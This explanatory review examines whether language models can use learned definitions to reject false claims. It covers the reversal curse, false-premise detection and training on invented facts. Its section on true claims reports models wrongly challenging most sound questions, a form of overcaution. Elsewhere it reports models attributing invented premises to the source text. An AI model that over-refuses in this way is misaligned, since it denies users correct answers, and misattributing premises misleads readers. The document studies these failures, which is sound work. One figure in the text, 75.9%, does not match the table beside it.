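# Can language models use stored definitions to reject implausible claims in other formats?

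## What it takes for a model to reject a false claim

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They learn many definitions from their training text, and a true definition rules out some other claims. For example, insulin is a hormone that lowers blood sugar, so it cannot be a hormone that raises it. A model may define insulin correctly and still accept the opposite claim when it appears as an assumption in a question, an instruction or a medical report. People use models to read documents, check claims and act on requests, and some of the text they give the models is mistaken or deliberately misleading. They can rely on a model more for this work if it can use its definitions to reject false claims.

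### One definition in six formats

KidsHealth's *Definition*, written for the general public, describes insulin as a hormone that lowers the level of glucose, or sugar, in the blood. This one fact is relevant to at least six kinds of input.

| Format | Example | A response that uses the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What does insulin do to blood sugar? | It lowers it. |
| Reversed question | Which hormone lowers blood sugar? | Insulin. |
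| True-or-false question | True or false: insulin raises blood sugar. | False. |
| False premise | Why does insulin raise blood sugar? | It doesn't. It lowers it. |
| Instruction | Write a notice telling staff to give insulin to anyone whose blood sugar is too low. | A warning that insulin would push it lower still. |
| Document | Summarise a report with the line "The nurse gave insulin to bring the patient's low blood sugar back up." | A summary that points out the error. |

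Insulin is the only hormone that lowers blood glucose, while five others raise it (Colberg, 2022, *Why Glucagon Matters for Hypoglycemia and Physical Activity*), so the reversed question has a single right answer. Glucagon, one of the five, also comes from the pancreas and would be a tempting wrong answer.

The document conflicts with the definition of insulin only if it makes a claim about what insulin itself does. A report that a patient's blood sugar rose after an insulin injection doesn't contradict the definition, since the patient may have just eaten. Whether there is a conflict also depends on which definition the model learned. NIDDK's *Dictionary Definition*, from a US government health institute, describes insulin as helping to control blood glucose, without specifying whether insulin raises or lowers it. A model that had read only that entry would have to infer the direction from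 the rest of it, which describes insulin as helping the body use glucose for energy.

Changing only a question's format can change whether a model answers it correctly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, turned 11,842 exam questions into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions, with three wordings of each. They counted a format as solved when the model got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 12.08% of the questions in all four formats, and further training on all four raised that to 19.61%. The starting figure is low partly because a model that does not know an answer fails in every format. But models also often failed in one format on questions they had solved in another. Guessing somewhat inflates the rate of these mismatches, because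 random answers would solve the true-or-false version about half the time.

### Stored knowledge and context

A fact can reach a model's answer by two routes. A paper on educational testing, *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), gives the standard description of the prediction a model makes, which amounts to

$$P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}; \Omega)$$

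Here $w_t$ is the next token (a word or piece of a word), $w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}$ are the tokens before it, and Ω denotes the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. In finetuning, they continue training on a smaller set of texts chosen for some purpose.

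Stored knowledge is whatever the model can use from Ω. The context is the text the model is reading now, $w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}$. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction between the representation of the context, which the model recomputes on every pass, and information that finetuning makes part of the weights.

Models do not use information in their context and information learned in training equally well. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 readily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context, but that models finetuned on "A is B" fail to produce A when asked about B. So a test that prints the definition of insulin above the false claim shows little about whether a model could reject the claim if it had to recall the definition itself.

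Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, can bring stored facts into the context. If the model writes "insulin lowers blood sugar" in its reasoning, it can use that statement when generating every later token.

### Four steps to a rejection

Suppose the definition is not in the context. To reject "insulin raises blood sugar", a model then needs four things to go right.

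1. The weights hold the fact that insulin lowers blood sugar.
2. The wording of the claim triggers recall of that fact.
3. The network compares the fact with the claim.
4. The output states that the two conflict.

The list sorts the ways a rejection can fail. A network need not carry out the steps one at a time.

A model can fail to reject a false claim for different reasons that look the same to the user. If a model answers "Why does insulin raise blood sugar?" with a confident paragraph about insulin releasing sugar from the liver, it may never have learned the definition of insulin. It may have learned the definition in sentences so unlike the question that the question does not trigger it. Or the right fact may have been active in the network without preventing the false answer. More training data would help with the first problem but do little for the last. Each section below therefore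 names the steps that its experiments test.

The best evidence that models can store facts without being able to recall them comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and had it continue, or asked about the fact right after the passage. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two direct and two reversed. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall 25–33%. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The scoring can't explain all of the results, though. Models that struggled to produce the answer to a reversed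 question had no such disadvantage when picking it from a list, and reasoning let the models built for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

A smaller hint can also work. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors across 16 open models. For the reversed insulin question, that would mean starting the answer with "ins". The first token also narrows the possible answers, so some corrections may be good guesses.

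A model can fail at comparison even when everything it needs is in the context and it has nothing to recall. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a word problem about a man called Jones contains no prices, and the question asks for a total in dollars. The model replies that it cannot determine the total when the question adds only that Jones was born in Ohio. But when the question adds that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplies 14 by 3 and answers 42, without noting that the problem gives no price. In some answers to questions about encyclopedia passages, models attributed the invented premise to the passage itself. Those answers can't be defended as working from the user's assumption, as the Jones calculation could be.

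There is evidence for the last two steps from inside a network. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested Minerva-7B, an Italian model, on false versions of 25 facts in five framings. When the prompt asserted the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model got between one and four of the 25 wrong, depending on the framing. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, as in a question about how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, the model answered as if it were true in 18 of the 25 cases. It answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly. The model made 29 errors across the five framings, and in 25 of those errors the right answer appeared among the top candidates in its middle and later layers. Erasing the internal signal for the false answer restored the right one in 11 of those 25 cases, while erasing a random signal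 never did.

The model had evidently stored the facts, and in most of the failures it had recalled them. It is harder to tell whether it had also compared them with the claim, because the right answer can be active in the network without any comparison. The framings also differ in two ways, since the presupposing question both assumes the false claim and asks about something else. The results come from one small model tested on 25 facts.

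A model can also miss the fourth step while giving true information. Asked why insulin raises blood sugar, it might correctly explain how insulin moves sugar out of the blood without mentioning that the question's premise is false. For someone checking a document for deception, flagging the false premise matters more than giving the right answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) scored premise detection separately from answer accuracy, counting a false premise as detected only if the chatbot flagged or corrected it. The two abilities were partly independent, though the result is tentative because it covers only four models.

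### Why the test must include true claims

A high rejection rate is easy to get. Imagine a test with 50 false claims about hormones and 50 true ones.

| Model | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything false | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Calls everything true | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Uses its definitions, with some mistakes | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 85% |

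On false claims alone, the first model scores perfectly and beats the third. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true claims and on false claims, is only 50%, the same as random guessing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses this measure, and its general formula for verification also accounts for how often users bring false claims.

Real models come close to the first row. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, asked models whether the assumptions behind questions about cancer were true. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, rejected all 100 false assumptions but accepted only 20 of the 116 true ones. Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial model from Google, rejected 93 of the false assumptions and accepted 38 of the true ones. It accepted 74% of the true assumptions when the questions were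 about simpler encyclopedia facts, so the bias toward rejection depends on the subject.

Wang and colleagues also checked 100 questions from real conversations and found false assumptions in about 13. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary questions would include about 130 with a false assumption. If OLMo's two rates held for these questions, it would challenge all 130, but it would also challenge about 720 of the 870 sound ones, so more than four in five of its challenges would be mistaken.

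Telling a model to look for false assumptions can produce the same pattern. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 real user questions with false premises and 120 without. Under an ordinary prompt, the model challenged none of the false premises. When instructed to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the questions without false premises, in one case by denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% and 78%, so it did not distinguish between the two kinds of question. Wagner concludes that the instruction changes the model's threshold for challenging a question without changing its knowledge.

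In other tests, models accept too many false claims. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 requests for recommendations and on copies that differed only in one faulty premise. The models caught 49.45% of the faulty requests and wrongly flagged 0.55% of the clean ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on users' own devices. The model answered 69.1% of questions with false premises as if the premises were sound, and refused 0.7% of the control questions. The clean requests and control questions are needed to tell whether the models caught faults by recognising errors or by objecting at random.

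A model biased towards "no" will answer the yes-or-no question "Does insulin raise blood sugar?" correctly without using the definition of insulin. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured "no" regardless of what it meant in the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Asking "Does insulin lower blood sugar?" as well exposes either bias, because a biased model will tend to give the same answer to both questions.

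The choice of false claims matters too. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is far easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model could reject "Banana" just because a fruit is not a city.

### Why researchers teach invented facts

Insulin is a useful illustration but a poor test case, because a model's training text probably includes the definition stated in both directions, as exam questions, and in articles correcting people who had it backwards. Only the developers could know which sentences about insulin are in the training text, and even they would struggle to count them in such a large dataset. If the model rejects "insulin raises blood sugar", it may have applied the definition in a new format, or it may be repeating a correction from its training text. With an obscure fact, failures are harder to interpret, because the fact may never have been in the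 training text.

Researchers avoid this problem by making up facts. Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on sentences about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Davidson and colleagues made up a disease, Blue Striped Axzazari, and a cure for it, Hoibalbali. They finetuned models on ten plain statements of each fact, then asked for the cure, asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and offered a wrong cure to see whether the model would reject it. None of those questions had appeared in the finetuning, so a correct answer had to come from the statements or from luck, which the controls measure.

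A model that fails to reject a false claim about Hoibalbali might still reject one about insulin. It has learned about insulin in connection with diabetes, the pancreas, meals and injections, and any of these might help it reject the claim, whereas it learned about Hoibalbali from only ten sentences. Davidson and colleagues note that such sentences are cleaner and denser than ordinary text, and that their models learned the facts after pretraining instead of during it. Tests of released models on real facts therefore remain necessary, even though it is uncertain what text those models were trained on.

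## Training on invented facts and asking in reverse order

A reversed question asks for a fact in the opposite order from how the model learned it. The question contains no false claim for the model to compare with the stored fact or contradict, so it tests only storage and recall, the first two steps of a rejection.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, write a fact as $aRb$ and its reversal as $bR^{-1}a$, where $R$ is a relation and $R^{-1}$ its inverse. For example, if Tom Cruise ($a$) has Mary Lee Pfeiffer ($b$) as his mother, then she has him as her son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the words around "is" does not always give a valid reversal. "Insulin is a hormone" doesn't imply that every hormone is insulin. A fair test therefore needs descriptions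 that each fit only one thing.

### Invented celebrities

In their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, and sorted them into three sets of 30 facts. In the first set, the name always came before the description, as with Daphne Barrington and her film. In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts hold both ways. Every fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers finetuned four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on all three sets, then asked about the facts in the first two sets in new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

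| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name.

A model that ranked the right name second would still score zero, because the score counts only the top answer. So Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They ran each of the four model sizes three times and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the random name was on average slightly more likely. The finetuning had taught the models to produce the description from the name, but the output probabilities show no evidence that they also learned to produce the name from the description.

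The researchers tried several ways to help the models generalise, and none worked. The paraphrases and the third set of facts were two of these attempts. They also tried 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. When they raised the number of documents to 40,000, with 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each, the smallest GPT-3 still scored 0.0% in reverse. With Llama-7B they also tried prompt tuning, which trains only a prefix to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

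Yet GPT-4 and all four sizes of GPT-3 could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Given three worked examples, the GPT-3 models scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. The models could evidently follow the rule that connects the two orders, but they did not apply it to facts they were finetuned on.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models learn how relations are connected and whether they can recall names in reverse order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text said that A was the father of B but not that B was the son of A. Under the best training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", so they had learned how "father" and "son" relate.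 These questions kept the order used in training, with A before B. When the question gave B and asked for A, accuracy fell substantially.

How much the reversal problem hinders document checking depends on whether the text names its subject or only describes it. Suppose a model has read about insulin only in sentences that start with "insulin", and a document claims that the hormone that lowers blood sugar comes from the liver. To reject the claim, the model must first get from the description to insulin, then recall that insulin comes from the pancreas. If the document instead claims that glucagon is the hormone that lowers blood sugar, the model can start from glucagon, recall that it raises blood sugar, and catch the error without reversing anything.

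### Reversed instructions

Berglund and colleagues also applied the same test to instructions. They wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". In one dataset, each instruction gave the question first and then the answer to use. In the other, each instruction gave the answer first and then the question it was for. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. For the other 100, it included only the instruction.

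Llama-1 models of three sizes gave the right answer to more than 80% of these held-out questions when the instruction had put the question first, and to less than 7% when it had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably luck, because the answers were related in topic to their questions, so a model repeating a plausible answer from training would sometimes be right.

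A rule for handling false claims might fail for the same reason. A model finetuned on "Give a warning when you see this claim" might not give the warning when the claim appears, because the sentence puts the response before the trigger. Putting the claim first would be an easy precaution, though the experiment tested only simple questions and models from 2023.

### Real celebrities

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, without finetuning, on facts about real people. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it answered correctly 33% of the time.

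The two percentages have different bases. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so its score in the easier direction on those pairs is necessarily 100%. This selection widens the gap, because it drops every pair for which GPT-4 knew the child but not the parent. The scoring rule narrows the gap, because GPT-4 had ten tries at each child and needed to succeed only once. The researchers allowed this because the question asked for any child, and a model might correctly name a brother or sister of the celebrity. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) deals with that problem more directly by rebuilding the test with a list of all the children of each parent.

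GPT-4 might also have stored some of the children's names but not given them, since OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. A harder problem is that GPT-4's training text is unknown. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the parent's name rarely came before the celebrity's in that text, and they call their conclusion tentative.

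### Showing the model both orders

The remedies that work put the missing order into the training. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, finds this aim behind all the methods it covers. The most direct is reverse training, from Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. The model trains on each text twice, once as written and once backwards, and always predicts the next token. They compared several ways of turning a text around. Applied to one short sentence, three of them would give:

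| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time |
| Reverse the words | Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne |
| Reverse the words but keep names whole | A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington |
| Cut at random points and reverse the pieces | Through Time / A Journey / Barrington directed / Daphne |

A fourth method reverses the tokens, which can break up words as well.

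The choice of method matters a great deal. Golovneva and colleagues finetuned Llama-2 7B on the invented celebrities and asked in reverse:

| Finetuning | Facts taught name first | Facts taught description first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random pieces of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names whole when reversing the training text helps the model produce names but not descriptions, because the words of a description still end up in reverse order. Reversing the text in random pieces preserves a description if a piece is long enough to hold it. Scores on questions in the trained order hardly changed. An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens, a looser standard than Berglund and colleagues' exact match.

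Even when models can answer in reverse order, the question may have to include many details. On invented biographies, models trained with the last two methods could name a person about 98–100% of the time when given all six recorded details, but almost never when given only the date of birth. A document with a false claim about an unnamed person may well supply only one such detail.

The gains were smaller when Golovneva and colleagues used reverse training to pretrain a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On a version of the celebrity test that allowed ten tries, the model named the child for 10.4% of parents, against 3.9% for an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing. Both figures are low partly because models this small have learned about few celebrities' parents. When asked to name the parents instead, the ordinary model also got only 3.9% in ten tries.

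Reverse training doubles the number of tokens, so with a fixed amount of computing, a developer can use only half as much original text. On nine standard benchmarks, the reverse-trained models averaged between 47.6% and 48.8%, while the ordinary model with twice the text averaged 49.4%. An ordinary model limited to the same text as the reverse-trained ones averaged 47.5%. The method therefore reduces general ability somewhat when computing is the limit, but not when the supply of text is the limit.

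Training on reversed text may also make a model worse at detecting false claims. In the table of examples, the version that keeps names whole reads as an ordinary false statement that a film directed a person. Golovneva and colleagues argue that a model can recognize reversed text from its syntax. That seems likely for a long passage, but a short sentence may offer no clue. In their main experiments, they did not test whether such training makes a model more likely to accept false claims.

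Other methods leave the text in order and change what the model has to predict. Lv and colleagues finetuned GLM, which can learn by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. When trained this way on the name-first facts, the smaller version scored 88% on questions asked in reverse order and the larger scored 74%. Both scored 0% when trained with ordinary next-token prediction.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried a similar exercise on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row, first with some words hidden and then in full. When the first copy hides the name, the model reads the description and then has to predict the name. This raised its score on reversed questions about the invented celebrities from near zero to 45.0%. The score was 0% when the researchers never hid the names, so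 hiding words helped only because it made the model practise the reversed question. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report that a data recipe called the identity bridge reaches about 50% in a model with one billion parameters.

Developers would save much of this effort if training a model to reverse some facts enabled it to reverse others. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* with two collections of invented categories and their properties. They added generated inferences, including reversals, to the training text for only one collection. The model improved on reversed questions about that collection, but on the other it did no better than after ordinary finetuning. A developer who relied on added text would have to cover every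 fact that a user might ask about in reverse.

### Current models

The 33% figure for GPT-4 is out of date. In the Wikipedia tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 without reasoning answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had stored. Reasoning added about 12 points to the direct score and 19 to the reversed score, so the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

When they answered without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on forward ones. Each of the larger models missed only the reversed questions for 40–50% of the facts it failed to recall. Reasoning narrowed the gap in most models, but not in the Gemma 3 family, which wasn't trained specifically to reason and was only prompted to reason step by step.

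The gap is much larger for text that almost always appears in one order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. It supplied the next line 82.7% of the time but the preceding line only 34.3% of the time. The paper also introduces LLaDA, a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting them from left to right. LLaDA scored 48.8% on the next line and 42.4% on the preceding line. Its gap is smaller mainly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at the next line. On the preceding line, it beat GPT-4o by 8 points and Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, by 4.

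In an August 2026 summary of their study, Calderon and colleagues call the reversal curse a recall problem, citing the models' success at picking reversed answers from a list. This explanation fits facts the models may have read in both orders, but it fits the invented celebrities less well, because for them the right name was no more likely than a random one.

Chaudhry and colleagues repeated the invented-celebrity experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model that can reason before it answers. After ordinary finetuning, the model failed on reversed questions even with 16 attempts at each. They then trained it to reason about what it had learned, first on sample reasoning from another model and then by rewarding correct answers. It improved, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, far below its accuracy when the facts were in its prompt.

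In a successful example, the question asks for a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model's reasoning goes through more than a dozen wrong names, recalling what each person did and moving on: an architect, a hoverboard racer, a writer. It never has to reverse a fact. Bayes' rule shows why such a search can work:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) \propto P(\text{description} \mid \text{name}) \times P(\text{name})$$

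Training on name-first sentences teaches the model the first factor on the right. The second factor is the chance that the model guesses the name, which the researchers had to raise by also training it to produce random names from the list. The search fails if the model never guesses the right name, or guesses it but misjudges whether it fits. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the model checked its guesses unreliably. It also had only 120 names to try. Searching through everyone who might fit a description in a real document would be much harder, unless the description led the model to guess likely names.

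The failure of Gemini 2.5 Flash is surprising because it was the only model in Calderon and colleagues' study that did no worse on reversed questions. The most likely explanation is that its pretraining text contained many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders, while the finetuning text contained the facts about the tested celebrities in only one. Differences between pretraining and finetuning on a small set of sentences could also explain part of the contrast. But Berglund and colleagues cite work by Grosse and others, who traced the outputs of pretrained models back to their training text and found that, in pretraining too, passages in the matching order had far more influence than passages in the opposite order. A good score on reversed questions about Wikipedia facts is therefore weak evidence that a model can reverse facts that appear in its training text in only one order, such as the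 side effects of a new drug described in a handful of papers.

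## Training on invented facts and asking for a true-or-false verdict

A reversed question gives one of the two terms in a fact, and the model has to produce the other. A true-or-false claim gives both, so the model can start from whichever term helps it recall the fact, as in the glucagon example. A model that fails a reversed question may therefore still be able to reject a false claim about the same fact. But the verdict also depends on the last two steps of a rejection, comparison and output.

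### Picking the answer from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tested what happens when a question supplies the missing term. They finetuned six open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on facts about the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment. They then asked an open question and a multiple-choice question about each person, with four options taken from the same set of facts. The table gives the range of scores across the six models.

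| Order in training | Name the person, no options | Pick the name from four | Pick the description from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% | 24.2–28.2% |

Models that had learned the facts name first could almost never produce the name from a description, but they usually recognised it in a list, where guessing would score 25%. This is probably because each name in the list lets the model recall that person's description in the order it learned, and the model then picks the name whose description fits.

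The second row shows a more surprising result. These models could name the person from the description about nine times in ten without answer options, but did no better than chance when choosing the right name from four.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start recall from names. They told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. In 70–100% of answers, depending on the model and the kind of question, that fact began with a name. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece and chose Pendleton. The original chat models, before finetuning, showed the same tendency with real celebrities.

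Neither larger models nor longer training removed the problem. Two models with 70 billion parameters also scored near 25% on the description-first facts, as did smaller models after 20 passes through the training text instead of three. Adding sample multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved scores only on questions about those people. Lv and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank training method, which counters the reversal curse, did not help either. Two models trained this way scored 88–92% on reversed open questions about the name-first facts, but only 25–33% on multiple-choice questions about the description-first facts.

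This suggests that training text for definitions should put the term first. A model that had read only "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is called insulin" might answer the open question correctly and still have nothing to compare with a false claim about insulin. This suggestion extrapolates from people to terms, though the researchers found the same pattern with invented novels and their plots.

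Order matters much less for released models. Calderon and colleagues tested 13, and nine did better on reversed multiple-choice questions than on direct ones.

Picking from a list is still easier than judging a single claim, because one of the options is always right and the model never has to say no. Let $f$ be how well a claim fits what the model has stored. To pick from a list, the model needs only

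$$f(\text{true claim}) > f(\text{false claim})$$

To judge claims one at a time, it also needs a threshold $\delta$ that separates them:

$$f(\text{true claim}) > \delta > f(\text{false claim})$$

Davidson and colleagues note the same difference in older work on databases of facts. A model whose threshold for accepting claims is too low could answer every multiple-choice question correctly and still accept every false claim.

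### Questions that need a step of working out

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked models yes-or-no questions and found that the models often failed them even when they could state the relevant fact perfectly. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as date of birth and subject studied at university. They then finetuned the models on example questions about up to half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had therefore been trained on the biography of everyone in the test and on the same type of question, but never on the test questions themselves.

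The researchers tested four abilities. The first, retrieval, is stating a fact, and it depended heavily on how varied the biographies were. Models trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, answered 9.7% of direct questions correctly, compared with more than 96% for models trained on five differently worded biographies per person with the sentences shuffled. Accuracy on inverse search, which is finding a person from facts about them, stayed near zero whenever the training text put the name first, consistent with the reversal curse.

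The other two abilities, classification and comparison, are closer to judging a claim. To answer "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?", a model has to recall that she was born in October and then work out that the tenth month is even. The researchers also gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked about the scores. All these questions name the person, so the model can recall the fact in the order it learned it, and the reversal curse does not apply. The table shows results after finetuning on questions about 50,000 people.

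| Question | Guessing | Answer at once | Write the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than someone else? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Remainder when the subject's score is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Studied a luckier subject than someone else? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

For 98% of people, the models could name the subject that person had studied. But when they had to answer immediately, they were barely better than chance at comparing two people's subjects. A larger model, trained on data about five million people and 2.5 million example questions, also stayed close to chance.

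The 75.9% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the models had examples about 10,000 people and only had to sort 12 months into odd and even.

The second operation seems to be the obstacle, since the models did well on a simple lookup. When the question asked for the luckiness score itself, which just gives the subject another name, they immediately answered 91.7% correctly. When it asked for the remainder after dividing that score by 5, their accuracy fell to 31.6%.

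Writing the fact first removed almost all of the difficulty, but the models had to do it during the test as well as in training. When half of the training examples included the written-out fact and the test did not allow it, accuracy on comparing subjects was 55.0%. The mistakes that remained with writing came mostly from recalling the wrong fact. On even months, for example, models finetuned on 10,000 people wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If they then always classified it correctly, and guessed after writing a wrong month, they would score

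$$0.910 + 0.090 \times 0.5 = 0.955$$

They actually scored 94.2%.

GPT-4 had the same weakness with real people. In a shorter version of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that GPT-4 gave the right date of birth for 99% of 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies. When asked for a short yes-or-no answer on whether each person was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. In the examples they show, it answered correctly after writing out the dates. The failure therefore matters most today when developers turn off reasoning to save time or money.

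### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

The results of Davidson and colleagues seem to show the opposite. In their experiments, models could judge claims about an invented fact before they could state the fact. The researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

The researchers made up 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact, giving 1,500 training sentences. They finetuned four families of open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) at two sizes each, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them after every pass through the sentences. To test generation, they asked for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, an invented disease. To test verification, they asked whether Hoibalbali was the correct cure. They also asked whether it was incorrect, to offset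 any bias towards answering "true". The prompts told the models to reason before answering.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could judge a fact with accuracy well above chance but almost never produce it. The larger models closed this gap sooner, and the smaller Phi-4 never closed it. Training loss, the measure of prediction error that developers usually watch, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

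The gap may arise partly because a verdict only requires choosing between two words, while writing "Hoibalbali" requires getting several tokens right. An earlier study by Song and others found no gap for one model on a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts appeared often enough in the model's training data for it to master both tasks.

The experiment provides better evidence about accepting true claims than about rejecting false ones. The false claims combined an invented term with a real one, for example by naming Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. Accuracy on these claims changed little after the finetuning, so the improvement in verification seems to have come mainly from accepting the claims the models had been taught. A model can also reject a made-up cure for malaria using what it learned about malaria before the finetuning. A harder test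 would offer a believable wrong cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, but the researchers avoided pairing two invented terms because such a claim has no clear right answer.

They next tested how well the two abilities survived further training, by taking models that had learned the invented facts and training them on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Generation collapsed, while verification declined slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had spent longer on the invented facts. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because a model that has forgotten everything will still get about half of the verdicts right but almost none of the names. But verification stayed above chance, so a model that can no longer state a definition may still recognise it.

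#### Changing a fact

In the last of these experiments, the researchers rewrote all ten paraphrases of each fact with a new answer and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer when asked and practically stopped giving the old one. But when the researchers proposed each answer in turn, the models accepted both as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

This is the study's most worrying result for anyone checking documents. A developer who tested the update by asking questions would conclude that it had worked, but the model would still approve a document containing the outdated fact. Ordinary training could easily cause this problem, because new information rarely comes with a statement that the old information is wrong.

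Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake, however. One of the training sentences reads "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", but a disease can have two cures, so learning of a second is no reason to reject the first. Accepting both is a more serious problem for facts that allow only one answer, such as who currently holds an office. Many definitions, such as that of insulin, are safer because their wording rules out the false claim.

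### How much a verdict is worth

The value of a model's verdicts depends on how often the claims it sees are false. Davidson and colleagues express this with a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the share of claims that are false. The expected accuracy of the verdicts, which they call verification utility, is

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true claim}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{false claim})$$

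They then subtract the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict:

$$U'_V = U_V - \max(\alpha,\ 1-\alpha)$$

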